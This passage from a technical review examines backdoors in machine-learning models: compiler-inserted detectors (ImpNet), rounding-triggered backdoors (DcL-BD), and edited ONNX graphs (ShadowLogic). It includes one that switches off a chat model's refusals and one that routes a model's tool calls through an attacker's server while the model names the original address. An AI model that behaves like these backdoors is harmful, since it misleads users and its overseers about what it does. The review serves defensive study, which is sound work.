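Obtaining the reference is the hard part. Even common versions of ResNet18 differ from the published design, so checking for equivalence with that design would reject many harmless models. The only trustworthy reference may also be written in a different framework from the suspect model. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) presents a checker that compares implementations across frameworks and discovers new rewrite rules during verification, instead of relying on a fixed list. A model with a new or automatically designed structure may have no reference, in which case someone has to read the graph and decide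 what belongs in it, which people do unreliably.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a defender can sometimes get correct answers from a backdoored model without locating the backdoor or even knowing whether there is one.

The idea comes from an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose that the correct answer f(x) is a linear function, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and that all numbers wrap around at some maximum, as hours do on a clock. The model h gives the correct answer on 99% of inputs, but an attacker controls the rest. To find f(x) for a suspicious input x, the defender picks a random r and computes

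$$h(x + r) - h(r)$$

Adding r scrambles x and removes the trigger. Taken separately, x + r and r are both completely random inputs, and the model has a 1% chance of being wrong on each. The difference between its two outputs is therefore correct at least 98% of the time, whatever x contains. If the defender repeats this with 11 random values of r and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error is less than one in 30 million.

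The method uses only the model's answers, so it works equally well against weight backdoors, architectural backdoors and triggers locked by cryptography. The size of the model affects only how much compute the extra queries take.

The guarantee depends on the task's mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a function dominated by a few strong frequencies. Reading licence plates has no known structure of this kind. Adding a random image to a photograph of a plate produces noise, and subtracting one answer from another cannot recover the correct reading of the original.

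## Backdoors that appear during compilation

Excision, retraining and equivalence proofs all end with a checked graph, but the service then compiles that graph and uses the compiled version to answer users. A malicious compiler can add a backdoor to a clean model during this step. Even an uncompromised compiler can activate a dormant backdoor if the attacker has prepared the model so that tiny changes in rounding alter its behaviour.

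### What a compiler changes

To make a model faster, a deep learning compiler fuses several operators into one, so the chip reads its memory less often. It reorders calculations, for example by having two processor cores each add up half of a long list. It also lowers each operator, translating it into simpler and simpler instructions until it reaches machine code.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example of fusion. The compiler replaces the formula on the left with the one on the right:

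$$\frac{(0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}} \;\Rightarrow\; 0.1x + 0.2$$

The two formulas are mathematically equal, but their results on a computer can differ in the last digits because the computer rounds after each step and the second formula has fewer steps.

### A compiler that adds a detector

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) modified TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, so that it adds a trigger detector to the model it compiles. The detector returns 0 or 1, and the compiled graph uses multiplication to choose between the normal output and the attacker's.

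ImpNet is an architectural backdoor that exists only in the compiled graph. The training data, the model's source code and the weights are all clean. Retraining doesn't help, because the compiler adds the backdoor's trigger detector again the next time it runs.

The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, the detector measures the gaps between repeated uses of one word, such as "and". The attacker can also use blank braille characters, which look like spaces and which the model reads as unknown words. In an image, the detector checks which values in each colour channel of a 10 × 10 pixel patch equal a reference value. The values need to differ by only one step of brightness, so a person can't see the pattern.

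The attack succeeded 100% of the time and did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The added running time was negligible.

Clifford and colleagues give the text trigger's size as 22 bits and the image trigger's as 300 bits. Each bit doubles the number of patterns a defender would have to try, assuming the defender already knows the type of trigger.

The text trigger has seven gaps of one to nine words each, which gives 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns. At 1,000 tries per second, a defender could test them all in 80 minutes. The trigger is therefore safe only from people who don't know its form, and the paper claims only that it would deter "a casual defender". The trigger is very unlikely to appear by accident, and a search of Wikipedia found no match. Ordinary writing seldom puts so many uses of "and" so close together. The number of possible patterns alone does not explain the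 result, because Wikipedia contains far more than 4.8 million uses of "and".

The image trigger has one bit for each of its 300 colour values (three for each of 100 pixels), which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible patterns, too many for any search to cover. Even if every value in a patch had a 50% chance of matching, the chance of an accidental match would be about one in 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The detector needs exact values, so compressing the image as a JPEG or adding a little random noise would probably disable this version. Clifford and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add error correction to the trigger, as radio engineers do for weak signals, but they did not test this.

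### Where a defender could find the detector

The attacker could distribute a compiled model, distribute a compiler as a binary (a program in machine code), or contribute a malicious component to a compiler that other people maintain. How much the defender can inspect depends on which of these happened.

| Where the defender looks | Whether ImpNet is there |
|---|---|
| Training data, model source code, trained weights | No |
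| Compiler source code | Yes, if the attacker contributed code openly; no, if the attacker changed only the binary |
| Compiler's intermediate representation | Yes, from the point of insertion onwards |
| Machine code | Yes, but it is hard to recognise |
| Outputs of the running model | Only when someone uses the trigger |

A compiler usually has several intermediate representations. The first describes the whole graph, and later ones describe how each operator uses memory and parallel processors. Clifford and colleagues added their detector to the first. If an attacker added it to a later one instead, a defender who read only the first would not find it.

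To see how visible the detector is in machine code, they compiled BERT, a language model, and examined it with Ghidra, a tool that reconstructs readable code from a binary. The top level of the program looked the same as in a clean version. One function below it called three extra functions, which added about 600 lines to its 12,000. The extra functions had descriptive names, one of which mentioned a "sliding window". An attacker who distributes compiled models could remove these names, and Ghidra had already assigned generic names to 114 functions in the file that lacked them.

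Clifford and colleagues conclude that finding the detector this way is intractable in general. A defender with a clean compiled copy could find it much more easily by comparison, since the clean copy would lack those 600 lines.

A defender can also choose a more readable output format. TVM can compile the operators separately and leave the graph in a text file, which another program interprets when the model runs. The researchers chose the mode that compiles everything to machine code because it makes the original graph much harder to reconstruct.

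### How rounding can activate a backdoor

In the second case, the compiler is the official version and works as its developers intended. Chen and colleagues' attack, DcL-BD, uses the fact that the order of a sum can change its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic,

$$(10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 10^8 + (-10^8 + 1) = 0$$

As in the TrainVerify example, rounding removes the 1, because 32-bit numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart.

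Suppose a model calculates this sum, s, in the second order before compilation and in the first order afterwards. A neuron that computes ReLU(s − 0.5) then returns 0 in the original model and 0.5 in the compiled one. If any positive value from this neuron causes later layers to output the attacker's class, compiling the model activates a backdoor.

Compiling a normal model usually changes its outputs only slightly. Chen and colleagues compared three normal models with their compiled versions on 100 inputs each. The outputs always differed, but by less than a millionth, and the predicted class never changed.

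DcL-BD uses a threshold that lies inside one of these tiny gaps. The trigger is a small patch that pushes a value in an early layer to just below the threshold before compilation and just above it afterward. The attacker has trained the later layers to magnify this difference. Ordinary images stay below the threshold in both versions of the model.

The attacker changes only parameters, so DcL-BD is a weight backdoor. Like BadBone, it needs two conditions, and the victim unknowingly meets one of them, in this case by compiling the model.

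### What the attack achieved

Chen and colleagues tested DcL-BD on six image classifiers with 0.65 to 21 million parameters. They used three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime) and two kinds of hardware (an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip), which makes 36 combinations of model, compiler and hardware.

Before compilation, the model assigned inputs containing the trigger to the attacker's class about as often as random guessing would. After compilation, it did so 96.6% to 100% of the time, which the paper's abstract rounds up to 100%. On clean inputs, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.91% of the time. The backdoored model was up to three percentage points less accurate than one without the backdoor, but the victim would need such a model for comparison to notice.

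The attack also worked with two more compilers, Nvidia's TensorRT and one based on MLIR. It worked on two small language models too, succeeding 99% of the time.

Four backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse, gave the uncompiled models about the same scores as clean ones, as expected, since the trigger has no effect on those models. This suggests that models should be tested after compilation, but it does not show how well the detectors work, because the researchers did not run them on the compiled models.

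An attacker can restrict the backdoor to one compiler and one type of chip. In one test, the attack succeeded 99.79% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on the GPU and did no better than chance in the other five settings. A defender who tested a compiled model on hardware the attacker had not targeted would have missed the backdoor.

### Triggers in models that nobody altered

Chen and colleagues then looked for similar behaviour in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, using PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. For each model, they altered images until the two highest class scores were nearly equal, then checked whether compilation changed the predicted class. If it did, they replaced the less important pixels with random values, as long as at least 80% of the resulting images still changed class when the model was compiled. They called the remaining pixels a natural trigger and found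 one in 31 of the models.

Natural triggers are much less useful to an attacker than DcL-BD's, partly because they are large. In one example, the researchers could replace 25,373 pixels, but if the image had the common size of 224 × 224, about half of it still belonged to the trigger. The method also only switches the answer between two classes that the model already found almost equally likely. An attacker who wanted any image to produce a chosen class could not use a natural trigger to do it.

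The finding is better evidence that agreement on a test set does not prove agreement on every input. No one planted these disagreements, and an ordinary test would have missed them.

### Graphics chips and language models

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) extends the same idea by changing only the chip. Different Nvidia chips group the terms of a sum differently, so the results of even simple calculations vary. For a matrix calculation whose exact answer is 1, an A100 chip returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

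The attacker chooses a specific image and adjusts the model until the image lies almost on the boundary between two classes. Further small edits then make two chips classify it differently. With 32-bit numbers, this worked at least 94% of the time for every pair of chips that did not give identical results. However, the attack has no general trigger and affects only images the attacker selected in advance. It became ineffective with more than about four such images in the same model.

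Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, built a version with a reusable trigger for seven language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor needs a trigger phrase and one of three common optimisations. With the phrase present, the optimised models gave the attacker's answer this often, on average:

| Optimisation | What it changes | Attack success |
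|---|---|---|
| Inductor | Fuses operators and generates new code | 85.1% |
| CUDA Graphs | Records a sequence of operations and replays it | 61.7% |
| INT8 | Stores numbers in 8 bits | 95.4% |

Each task had only two possible answers, and some unmodified models already tended to give the attacker's, so these rates alone exaggerate the effect. A better measure is how often optimisation changed the answer. In the main comparison with Inductor, the models gave the correct answer to 89.5% of triggered inputs before optimisation and the attacker's answer to 86.0% afterwards. Optimisation must therefore have changed the answer from correct to the attacker's for at least 75.5% of triggered inputs. When the models were trained to behave this way without first amplifying the rounding differences, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 16%.

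The attack can still work when the victim uses different software from what the attacker prepared for. When Wang and colleagues moved the models from Inductor to vLLM, the average success rate fell to 55.3%, but it was still at least 50% in 17 of 28 cases.

### Comparing the source and compiled graphs

A defender can check whether the compiled graph computes the same function as the source graph, as Scalify does for models split across chips. This should work well against ImpNet, because the detector that ImpNet adds reads the input and changes the output, and nothing in the source graph corresponds to it.

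A trustworthy copy of the compiled graph is hard to get, because a malicious compiler could show the defender a clean graph and build the machine code from a different one. The defender therefore has to start the comparison from the finished machine code or extract the graph with tools that the attacker does not control.

A checker that ignores rounding, as TrainVerify does, would not detect DcL-BD. It would treat both versions of the sum s above as equal to 1, and so ReLU(s − 0.5) as 0.5 in both models, but on a real computer the original model returns 0.

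Möller and colleagues use an edit that shows the same problem. If W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and P is a matrix that shuffles their entries, then

$$W_1 W_2 = (W_1 P)(P^{-1} W_2)$$

The edit reorders the columns of the first matrix in a multiplication and the rows of the second to match. This leaves the product unchanged in exact arithmetic, but on a chip it changes the order of the additions, which can change the rounding. The edit raised the attack's success rate on one image model from 56% to 90%.

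A useful proof would need to bound the effect of rounding. If compilation can change each class score by at most ε, and the highest score leads the next by more than 2ε, the predicted class cannot change. For example, an ε of one millionth is too small to change a prediction when the top two scores are 3 and 2. But the defender needs an ε that holds for every input, and measurements on test images don't establish one. DcL-BD keeps the change caused by compilation tiny on clean images and magnifies it when the trigger is present.

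Chen and colleagues leave this kind of proof to future work. They discuss an existing method that checks individual compiler steps in MLIR, but it covers a limited set of them and mainly targets logical errors.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Reading the compiler's source code may not be enough to defend against ImpNet, because a compiler binary can contain malicious code that its source code doesn't. Ken Thompson described such a binary in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". It adds malicious code to certain programs, including new versions of the compiler itself. Once the binary exists, the attacker can remove the malicious code from the compiler's source, and anyone who compiles that source with the malicious binary gets another malicious binary.

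According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson demonstrated a backdoored compiler on an experimental victim and could then log in with full control and no password. The victim did not notice even after disassembling the binaries, because the compiler had tampered with the disassembler too. An attacker using ImpNet could similarly tamper with the tools that a defender uses to display a network's graph.

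Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed a test that uses a second, unrelated compiler. Comparing the output of two compilers directly is useless, because even honest ones produce different machine code for the same program. Wheeler's method avoids this by compiling twice:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler whose machine code differs from the suspect's, but which should behave as the source code specifies.
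2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.

If the suspect binary came from that source, the new compiler and the suspect are two versions of the same program and should produce the same output. The file from the second step should therefore match the suspect binary bit for bit. If the suspect contains Thompson's attack and the second compiler does not, the files will differ. The test requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) added a formal proof and demonstrated the test on three compilers, including GCC.

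The method shows only that a binary matches its source. If the attacker has added ImpNet to the source as an ordinary contribution, both compilations will include it, and someone still has to read the code to find it. Clifford and colleagues warn that automatic scanners won't find it, because the malicious code contains no programming error. The method also can't help someone who downloads a compiled model and never sees the compiler.

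Their demonstration was easier to detect than Thompson's because they changed a function in the part of TVM written in Python, and people normally distribute Python code as readable source. A defender could find such a change by comparing the installed files with the official release.

Against DcL-BD, Wheeler's test would succeed and the model would still be dangerous, since the compiler is exactly what its source says.

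### Compiling the model twice

A simpler way to use a second compiler is to compile the model with both compilers and compare the outputs of the two compiled models. Comparing them on ordinary inputs would reveal neither attack, because both models behave normally on those inputs. The comparison has to cover real requests so that it includes the attacker's.

A second compiled model is a poor reference for detecting DcL-BD, because both compiled models can give the same wrong answer. In one of Chen and colleagues' models, prepared for ONNX Runtime on the Intel processor, the attack had a 100% success rate in all six settings. The uncompiled model is a better reference because it gives the correct answer even when DcL-BD or ImpNet has corrupted the compiled one.

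Running both the compiled and uncompiled models on every request would cancel the speed gained by compiling. A service could instead store a sample of requests, run them through the uncompiled model later, and compare the outputs. This wouldn't stop the first attack, but it could reveal that the model has a backdoor and provide an input that triggers it.

None of the studies tested this check, and false alarms would be a problem. If the compiled and uncompiled models disagree on up to 0.09% of clean inputs, as in Chen and colleagues' results, a million requests could produce 900 disagreements. Most would probably be near ties, so a defender could focus on cases where the uncompiled model was confident. But this could miss an attack like Möller and colleagues', which is designed to place its target image near a tie.

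To detect ImpNet, Clifford and colleagues propose a related check that runs the model once on the original input and once with slight noise added. The noise should destroy the trigger, so a completely different answer would suggest a backdoor. The two runs have to stay separate, because a compiler that combined them into one program could put the backdoor in both. Noise is less reliable against rounding attacks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it reduced the attacks' average success rate from 85.0% to 47.1%, but on one model the rate fell only from 79% to 78%.

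They also considered compiling each layer separately, so that the compiler never has access to both the model's input and its final output. They point out that ImpNet could still pass its trigger along by copying it into an unimportant part of each layer's output.

### Verified compilation

A verified compiler comes with a proof that its output does what the source specifies. CompCert, a C compiler, is the best-known example. Translation validation instead checks each output separately and needs no proof about the compiler as a whole.

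Either approach could exclude ImpNet, because a program with an added detector does not do what the source specifies. Clifford and colleagues object that people construct these proofs using software that must also be trustworthy. They also point to earlier research, which found that even a correct optimisation can break a security guarantee in the source code, for example when the guarantee concerns something the compiler's definition of correctness leaves out.

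DcL-BD illustrates the second objection, because a compiler verified in exact arithmetic may still reorder sums and so would allow the attack. Requiring the proof to guarantee bit-identical results would make the attack impossible, but the compiler would have to give up many of the optimisations that make it worth using. None of the three compilers in Chen and colleagues' first study produced bit-identical results on any of the models tested.

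### Testing the compiled model itself

Both backdoors are present in the compiled model, so it is safest to test that model on the hardware that will run it. This test is much more promising for detecting DcL-BD than ImpNet.

ImpNet, a backdoor inserted during compilation, leaves the model's output unchanged on every input without the trigger, and its image trigger is too large to find by search. Trigger inversion would also fail, as it does with other backdoors that activate only on an exact trigger.

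DcL-BD's trigger is a small patch that makes the model assign almost any image to one class, which is the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse looks for. But Neural Cleanse needs gradients, and many compiled models no longer contain the functions that calculate them. The uncompiled model has these functions, but its backdoor is dormant. A defender could use detectors that need only the model's outputs, or a compiler that keeps the gradients, as Wang and colleagues say PyTorch's does. How well either option would work is an open question, because neither team reports running a detector on a compiled model.

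### Fine-tuning before compilation

Rounding attacks depend on very precise parameter values, so a defender can disrupt these attacks by training the model a little further on clean data. In Möller and colleagues' tests, a single training step left at most 6% of the backdoors working. Wang and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 2% or less on every model they tested, without reducing the models' accuracy.

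Chen and colleagues had weaker results with DcL-BD:

| Model | Success before fine-tuning | Success after | Rate for a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 18.4% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 99.99% | 4.8% | 1.1% |

They conclude that fine-tuning alone is not enough, partly because natural triggers also remained afterwards. Still, the attack lost most of its effect.

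Changing the numerical precision is less dependable. When Wang and colleagues increased it, the optimised models still gave the attacker's answer 77.1% of the time, and the unoptimised models' accuracy on triggered inputs fell from 89.1% to 23.0%. The higher precision made the two versions agree, mostly on the attacker's answer. This would help a defender who already had a triggered input, because they could see the backdoor before deployment.

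## Backdoors added to exported model files

Once a developer has exported a model, its graph is data in a file. An attacker who can write to that file can edit the graph without tampering with a compiler.

If the exported model is the linear regression y = xa + c, for example, an attacker can use ordinary software libraries to open the file, insert an operator between Add and the output, and save the result. The weights a and c keep their values, so a checksum that covers only the weights still matches. The next runtime that loads the file executes the new operator along with the old ones. The attacker needs no training data, source code or training run. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) point out in *ShadowLogic* that ONNX has no built-in check for such changes, and that other formats that store a graph, including TensorFlow's and Apple's CoreML, have the same weakness.

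People tend to trust ONNX files because they are safer than some older formats. A file in Python's pickle format can run any program when somebody opens it, and most scanners look for this. An ONNX file normally contains only mathematical operators, but adding a few to the graph is enough to change the model's answer, so a backdoor doesn't have to run a separate program.

### The 2024 announcement

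HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI, announced this kind of attack in October 2024. *ShadowLogic* (Wickens, Schulz and Bonner, 2024) demonstrated it on three models.

The first model was ResNet. When the 11 test pictures had a red square in the corner, the altered model labelled all of them "tench", a kind of fish. The original model labelled the same pictures correctly. A second altered version changed every "German shepherd" label to "Pomeranian". It needed no mark on the picture because its detector responded to the model's own output.

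The altered YOLO, a model that finds objects in video, stopped reporting a person whenever it also saw a cup. The backdoor's trigger detector checks whether the model has recognised a cup, so it suits real objects in front of a camera better than a detector that needs exact pixel values. However, the backdoor is harder to keep secret, because anybody drinking coffee from a cup in view of the camera would set it off.

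The third model was Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft. When given a trigger phrase, it produced a sentence that the researchers had stored in the model file.

These are demonstrations, and the ShadowLogic announcement gives no success rate for YOLO or Phi-3. Wickens and colleagues claim in it that the backdoors persist through fine-tuning, but they report no fine-tuning experiments. Childress and colleagues say that ShadowLogic survived full retraining on ImageNet, but the announcement includes no such test. They also class ShadowLogic as a compiler-time attack, although Wickens and colleagues edited the graph of a finished model.

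### Switching off a language model's refusals

HiddenLayer has published four pieces on ShadowLogic. Three are posts on the company's website, and the fourth, a 2025 paper by Schulz and colleagues, appeared in the proceedings of the peer-reviewed Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security.

Schulz and colleagues wanted a trigger that makes a chat model answer requests it would normally refuse. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal values. To find this direction, they ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through each model and took the difference between the two sets' average internal values. When the trigger phrase appears, the altered graph uses this difference to steer the model away from refusing.

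The attack success rate on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and from 0% to 70% for Llama 3.2 3B. Answers took about 1.2% longer, or 5 milliseconds on top of 400 milliseconds.

The size of the change leaves little doubt that the attack works, but the results section doesn't give the number of prompts or the rule for counting a success. It also doesn't report clean accuracy, only that ordinary answers looked the same as before. Someone who has the file could remove the refusals from their own copy without a backdoor, so the attack matters when somebody else runs the altered model as a service and relies on its refusals.

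It is also unclear how hard the backdoor is to detect. Schulz and colleagues write that they disguised its "if" condition as a matrix multiplication, yet the method they describe uses ONNX's If operator, which is easy to search for. They say that defenders can detect added control-flow operators, and they recommend signing the whole graph instead of only the weights. They did not test whether reviewers or scanners would notice the altered files.

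Their pseudocode may have another weakness. Taken literally, it activates the backdoor when any one token of the trigger phrase appears, whereas the 2024 version required all of them. If the model splits "ShadowLogic" into "Shadow" and "Logic", an ordinary prompt containing "Logic" would switch off the refusals, and users might well notice.

### What survives fine-tuning and conversion

HiddenLayer published its first measurements of persistence in August 2025, in *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025). Ring and Divyanshu used a small image classifier that decides whether a picture contains a person. They asked ChatGPT to write a backdoor into the model's definition, so that a red square in the corner would force the output "no person". They trained a weight backdoor with the same trigger into another copy of the model, then fine-tuned both copies on clean pictures.

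| Model | Clean accuracy | "No person" with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Architectural backdoor | 76.77% | 100% |
| Architectural backdoor, after fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Weight backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Weight backdoor, after fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The weight backdoor disappeared, although Ring and Divyanshu write only that its effectiveness more than halved. The model gave the attacker's answer slightly less often than a model with no backdoor, which gives it 36.16% of the time. The architectural backdoor was unaffected. It also kept working after they converted the model from PyTorch to ONNX, and from ONNX to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for fast execution on its chips.

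The result comes from a vendor, but it is credible because it agrees with what Langford and colleagues proved about detectors without weights. However, it covers one small model and one short training run, and the backdoor was in the source code before export. It therefore shows that export preserves a backdoor, but it is weaker evidence about backdoors added by editing the exported file.

Schulz and colleagues did not fine-tune their language models, and they consider it only plausible that the backdoors would persist. Fine-tuning might weaken the refusal backdoor, which pushes the model's internal values in a direction measured on one particular set of weights. The detector would stay intact, but what that direction represents in the model could change. The image backdoor avoids this problem because it overwrites the answer with fixed numbers, which work whatever the weights are.

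### Altered tool calls

Many language models can use tools by writing structured requests, such as an instruction to fetch a web page, which other software carries out. In *Agentic ShadowLogic*, Divyanshu (2026) altered an ONNX version of Phi-4 so that these requests go through the attacker's server. When the model writes a web address in a request, the backdoor inserts the server's address in front of it. The server records the request, fetches the real page and passes it back. The user receives the expected page, and the model's reply mentions only the original address.

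Some web addresses contain passwords or temporary access keys, which the server would also record. The server can also change what it returns. In a second demonstration, it added a hidden instruction to the page, and when the user asked which address the model had actually fetched, the model named the original one.

This backdoor activates when the model fetches a page as part of its normal work, so the attacker doesn't need a secret phrase and never has to send a request. It also activates in any test that involves fetching a page. A tester who reads only the model's replies would miss it, but one who logs the tool calls would see an unfamiliar server in the first call. A service could also stop this attack, without finding the backdoor, by blocking its tools from contacting unapproved servers. That block would not stop a backdoor that changed the amount of a payment or the recipient of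 an email within an approved system.

Divyanshu shows the attack in a video and screenshots but doesn't report a success rate or the number of attempts. He repeats that such backdoors can survive fine-tuning, but cites HiddenLayer's earlier research and doesn't test this on Phi-4. This post and the one by Ring and Divyanshu both end by recommending HiddenLayer's own scanner, but neither gives its false alarm rate.

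### Steering models that process images and text

The July 2026 preprint by Briglia and colleagues applies the idea behind the refusal backdoor to models that combine images and text. Their backdoor is in the provider's code, not in an ONNX file, although they list exported graphs among the places where an attacker could hide one. The attacker compares examples with and without the desired behaviour to calculate in advance the numbers that the backdoor will add to a layer's internal values. Thirty-two pairs of prompts were enough to make a model refuse harmless questions.

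The researchers also tested goals other than refusal. With the trigger present, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA labeled every harmful picture in two collections, nearly 20,000 in all, as harmless. In another test, the models almost always identified other companies' cars as BMWs.

Other results varied more. For ordinary captions with the trigger, a second model rated 91.4% of the pictures from the image generator FLUX-1 as violent, compared with 27.0% of those from the older Stable Diffusion 2.1. Both rates were close to zero without the trigger.

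The researchers also changed which pictures BLIP returned in an image search. The share of searches with a woman in the top result rose from 15.2% to 65.1%, but the share in which the correct picture came first fell from 34.8% to 11.7%. Users would probably notice such a large drop in accuracy, even if they missed the bias.

### What a false alarm rate means in a busy service

For each request, Briglia and colleagues' monitor compares the internal values of successive layers and produces a list of similarity scores, 12 for BLIP and 108 for Qwen3-VL. It misses few requests that contain a trigger, but it raises many false alarms in a service that handles many requests.

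Suppose a service receives a million clean requests a day, and an attacker sends 100 more with the trigger:

| | BLIP | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered requests caught | 92.4% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | 9.93% | 2.6% |
| False alarms per day | 99,300 | 26,000 |
| Real attacks caught per day | 92 | 100 |
| Alarms that are real | about 1 in 1,080 | 1 in 261 |

If each alarm took one minute to check, the BLIP service would need about 200 full-time reviewers. Automatic checks are more realistic. The service could send every flagged request to a second model from another source, which would add about 10% to its workload.

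BLIP's 9.93% false alarm rate is partly a result of the alarm threshold, which Briglia and colleagues set to produce false alarms on about 10% of clean requests. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more attacks, and they do not report how many more. The figure for Qwen3-VL comes from only 500 clean requests, 13 of which set off the alarm, so the true rate could reasonably lie between 1.5% and 4.4%, or 15,000 to 44,000 false alarms a day. A live service would also receive more varied questions than the test set, which could raise the rate.

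The service could make the alarms more useful by grouping them by the word that contributed most to each, though nobody has tested this. On BLIP, that word contained the trigger in 94.0% of cases, and removing or correcting it stopped the alarm in 87.8%. False alarms should be spread over many words, while a backdoor's alarms would accumulate on one. Ninety alarms a day caused by the same misspelled "of" would stand out even among 99,300.

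The BLIP test used the Cyrillic "o" as its trigger, while the search attack described above used the word "male" or "female", so the detection rate may not apply exactly to that attack.

The monitor's performance against ShadowLogic is unknown. The refusal backdoor changes internal values at many layers instead of one, which may weaken the signal. The backdoor that alters tool calls edits the model's output scores, which the monitor does not examine.

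### Flags on public model hubs

The attacks described so far all come from researchers. The evidence that anyone has used an architectural backdoor outside a laboratory comes mostly from Protect AI, a security company whose scanner, Guardian, checks models on Hugging Face. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), by 1 April 2025 the scanner had examined 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models.

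Protect AI's total covers every type of problem its scanner looks for, and the company gives no separate count for architectural backdoors. Of the four detection modules it had added since October 2024, one looks for these backdoors, and the other three look for files that can run code or write to the disk. Unlike Protect AI, Childress and colleagues present the figures in their introduction as findings of structures resembling architectural backdoors. The 352,000 issues are also not a count of attacks, because the company flags any file able to run arbitrary code, whatever the uploader intended.

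In their survey, Childress and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the models flagged for architectural backdoors are confirmed cases. In one passage, they call the models suspicious rather than confirmed, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate the suspected backdoors. In another, they describe Protect AI's findings as "the first confirmed examples" of insertion by a compiler or export tool, with branches that "lay dormant until specific input triggers were received".

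Protect AI's pages support only the cautious passage. The survey's evidence for the stronger claim is two warning codes, PAIT-ONNX-200 and PAIT-TF-200. Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats* explains the ONNX code with a general definition and a hypothetical example about a bank, and the page for the TensorFlow code is just as general. Neither page identifies an infected model, a trigger or a compromised export tool. Palo Alto Networks' current version has the same definition of an architectural backdoor, "typically a parallel path from model input to model output".

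This resembles Bober-Irizar and colleagues' rule against direct connections from input to output. Such a connection is a sensible reason to look at a model more closely, but harmless models can have one too. In July 2026, the scanner applied the same flag to *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, a model in Nvidia's account. An earlier entry, *uwg / upscaler*, lists a model as "Safe" overall but its architectural-backdoor result as "Suspicious". Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* invites users to dispute findings, so the company evidently doesn't regard them as final.

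### The SoccerTwos files

Childress and colleagues name only one example, "the popular *SoccerTwos* ONNX file". SoccerTwos is a football game in ML-Agents, a toolkit for training software players. Many people have trained a player for it and uploaded the result, so the name does not identify a single file.

Hugging Face marks SoccerTwos.onnx as suspicious in the *poca-SoccerTwos* repositories of HaiderAUT, beebeckzzz and adotryx. Four more users' repositories contain flagged copies saved during training. Antiraedus has one whose name suggests it was saved at step 312, when the player had barely begun to learn. vldnechai has several from around step 15 million, polyconnect has nine flagged files, and Suprabound has eight. Players for other ML-Agents games, such as those in *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* and *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget*, are labeled with the code PAIT-ONNX-200.

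The toolkit's exporter most likely gives all these files a structure that the scanner wrongly flags as a backdoor. For instance, ML-Agents models can take a second input that lists the moves currently allowed. This input joins the computation close to the output, so it would look like a parallel path. It is much less likely that so many unconnected hobbyists each planted a backdoor in a model that plays football.

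A compromised exporter could also put the same backdoor into every file, and the scan results can't rule this out. In the four repositories with training copies, the scanner marks the PyTorch version of each flagged model "Safe", but this doesn't show that the problem arose during export, because the scanner checks PyTorch files mainly for dangerous code. For polyconnect's file, it lists only components that store numbers, so that file probably contains weights and no graph to inspect.

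To settle this, someone would have to open one of the flagged graphs, trace the suspicious path and check whether any input makes that path change the player's moves. Neither Protect AI nor Palo Alto Networks appears to have published such an analysis. Hugging Face hosts at least one ONNX file that its uploader presents as backdoored, zm1990s's *backdoor.onnx*, but the file is in a repository called "Insecure-Model-Examples" and is evidently a sample for testing scanners.

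## Continuous verification from source code to running model

A scan result applies only to the scanned file, and the deployed file is usually a different one. Suppose the owner of the private road downloads a plate reader and pays an expert to audit it, and the expert finds nothing wrong. The owner then fine-tunes the model on local photographs, quantises it to 8 bits, exports it to ONNX, compiles it for the chip in a roadside camera and loads it. The first four steps each produce a new file. Anyone who can write to the owner's storage or controls one of the tools can add a backdoor after the audit. This is an example of reintroduction, in which a removed backdoor returns or a new one is added at a later stage of the build pipeline.

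Scans also detect only the threats they are designed to detect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malware in model files and backdoors in the weights as separate risks, so a clean malware scan is no evidence that the weights are safe.

### What may change at each step

The owner has to compare each version with the one before it and check the parts that the step between them should have left unchanged. The owner can't compare the camera's file directly with the audited one, because almost every byte differs for legitimate reasons.

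| Step | What may change | What must stay the same | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download and audit | Nothing | The whole file | The file with the publisher's signed original |
| Fine-tuning | Weights in the trained layers | The graph, and weights in frozen layers | The two graphs, operator by operator; the frozen layers, bit by bit |
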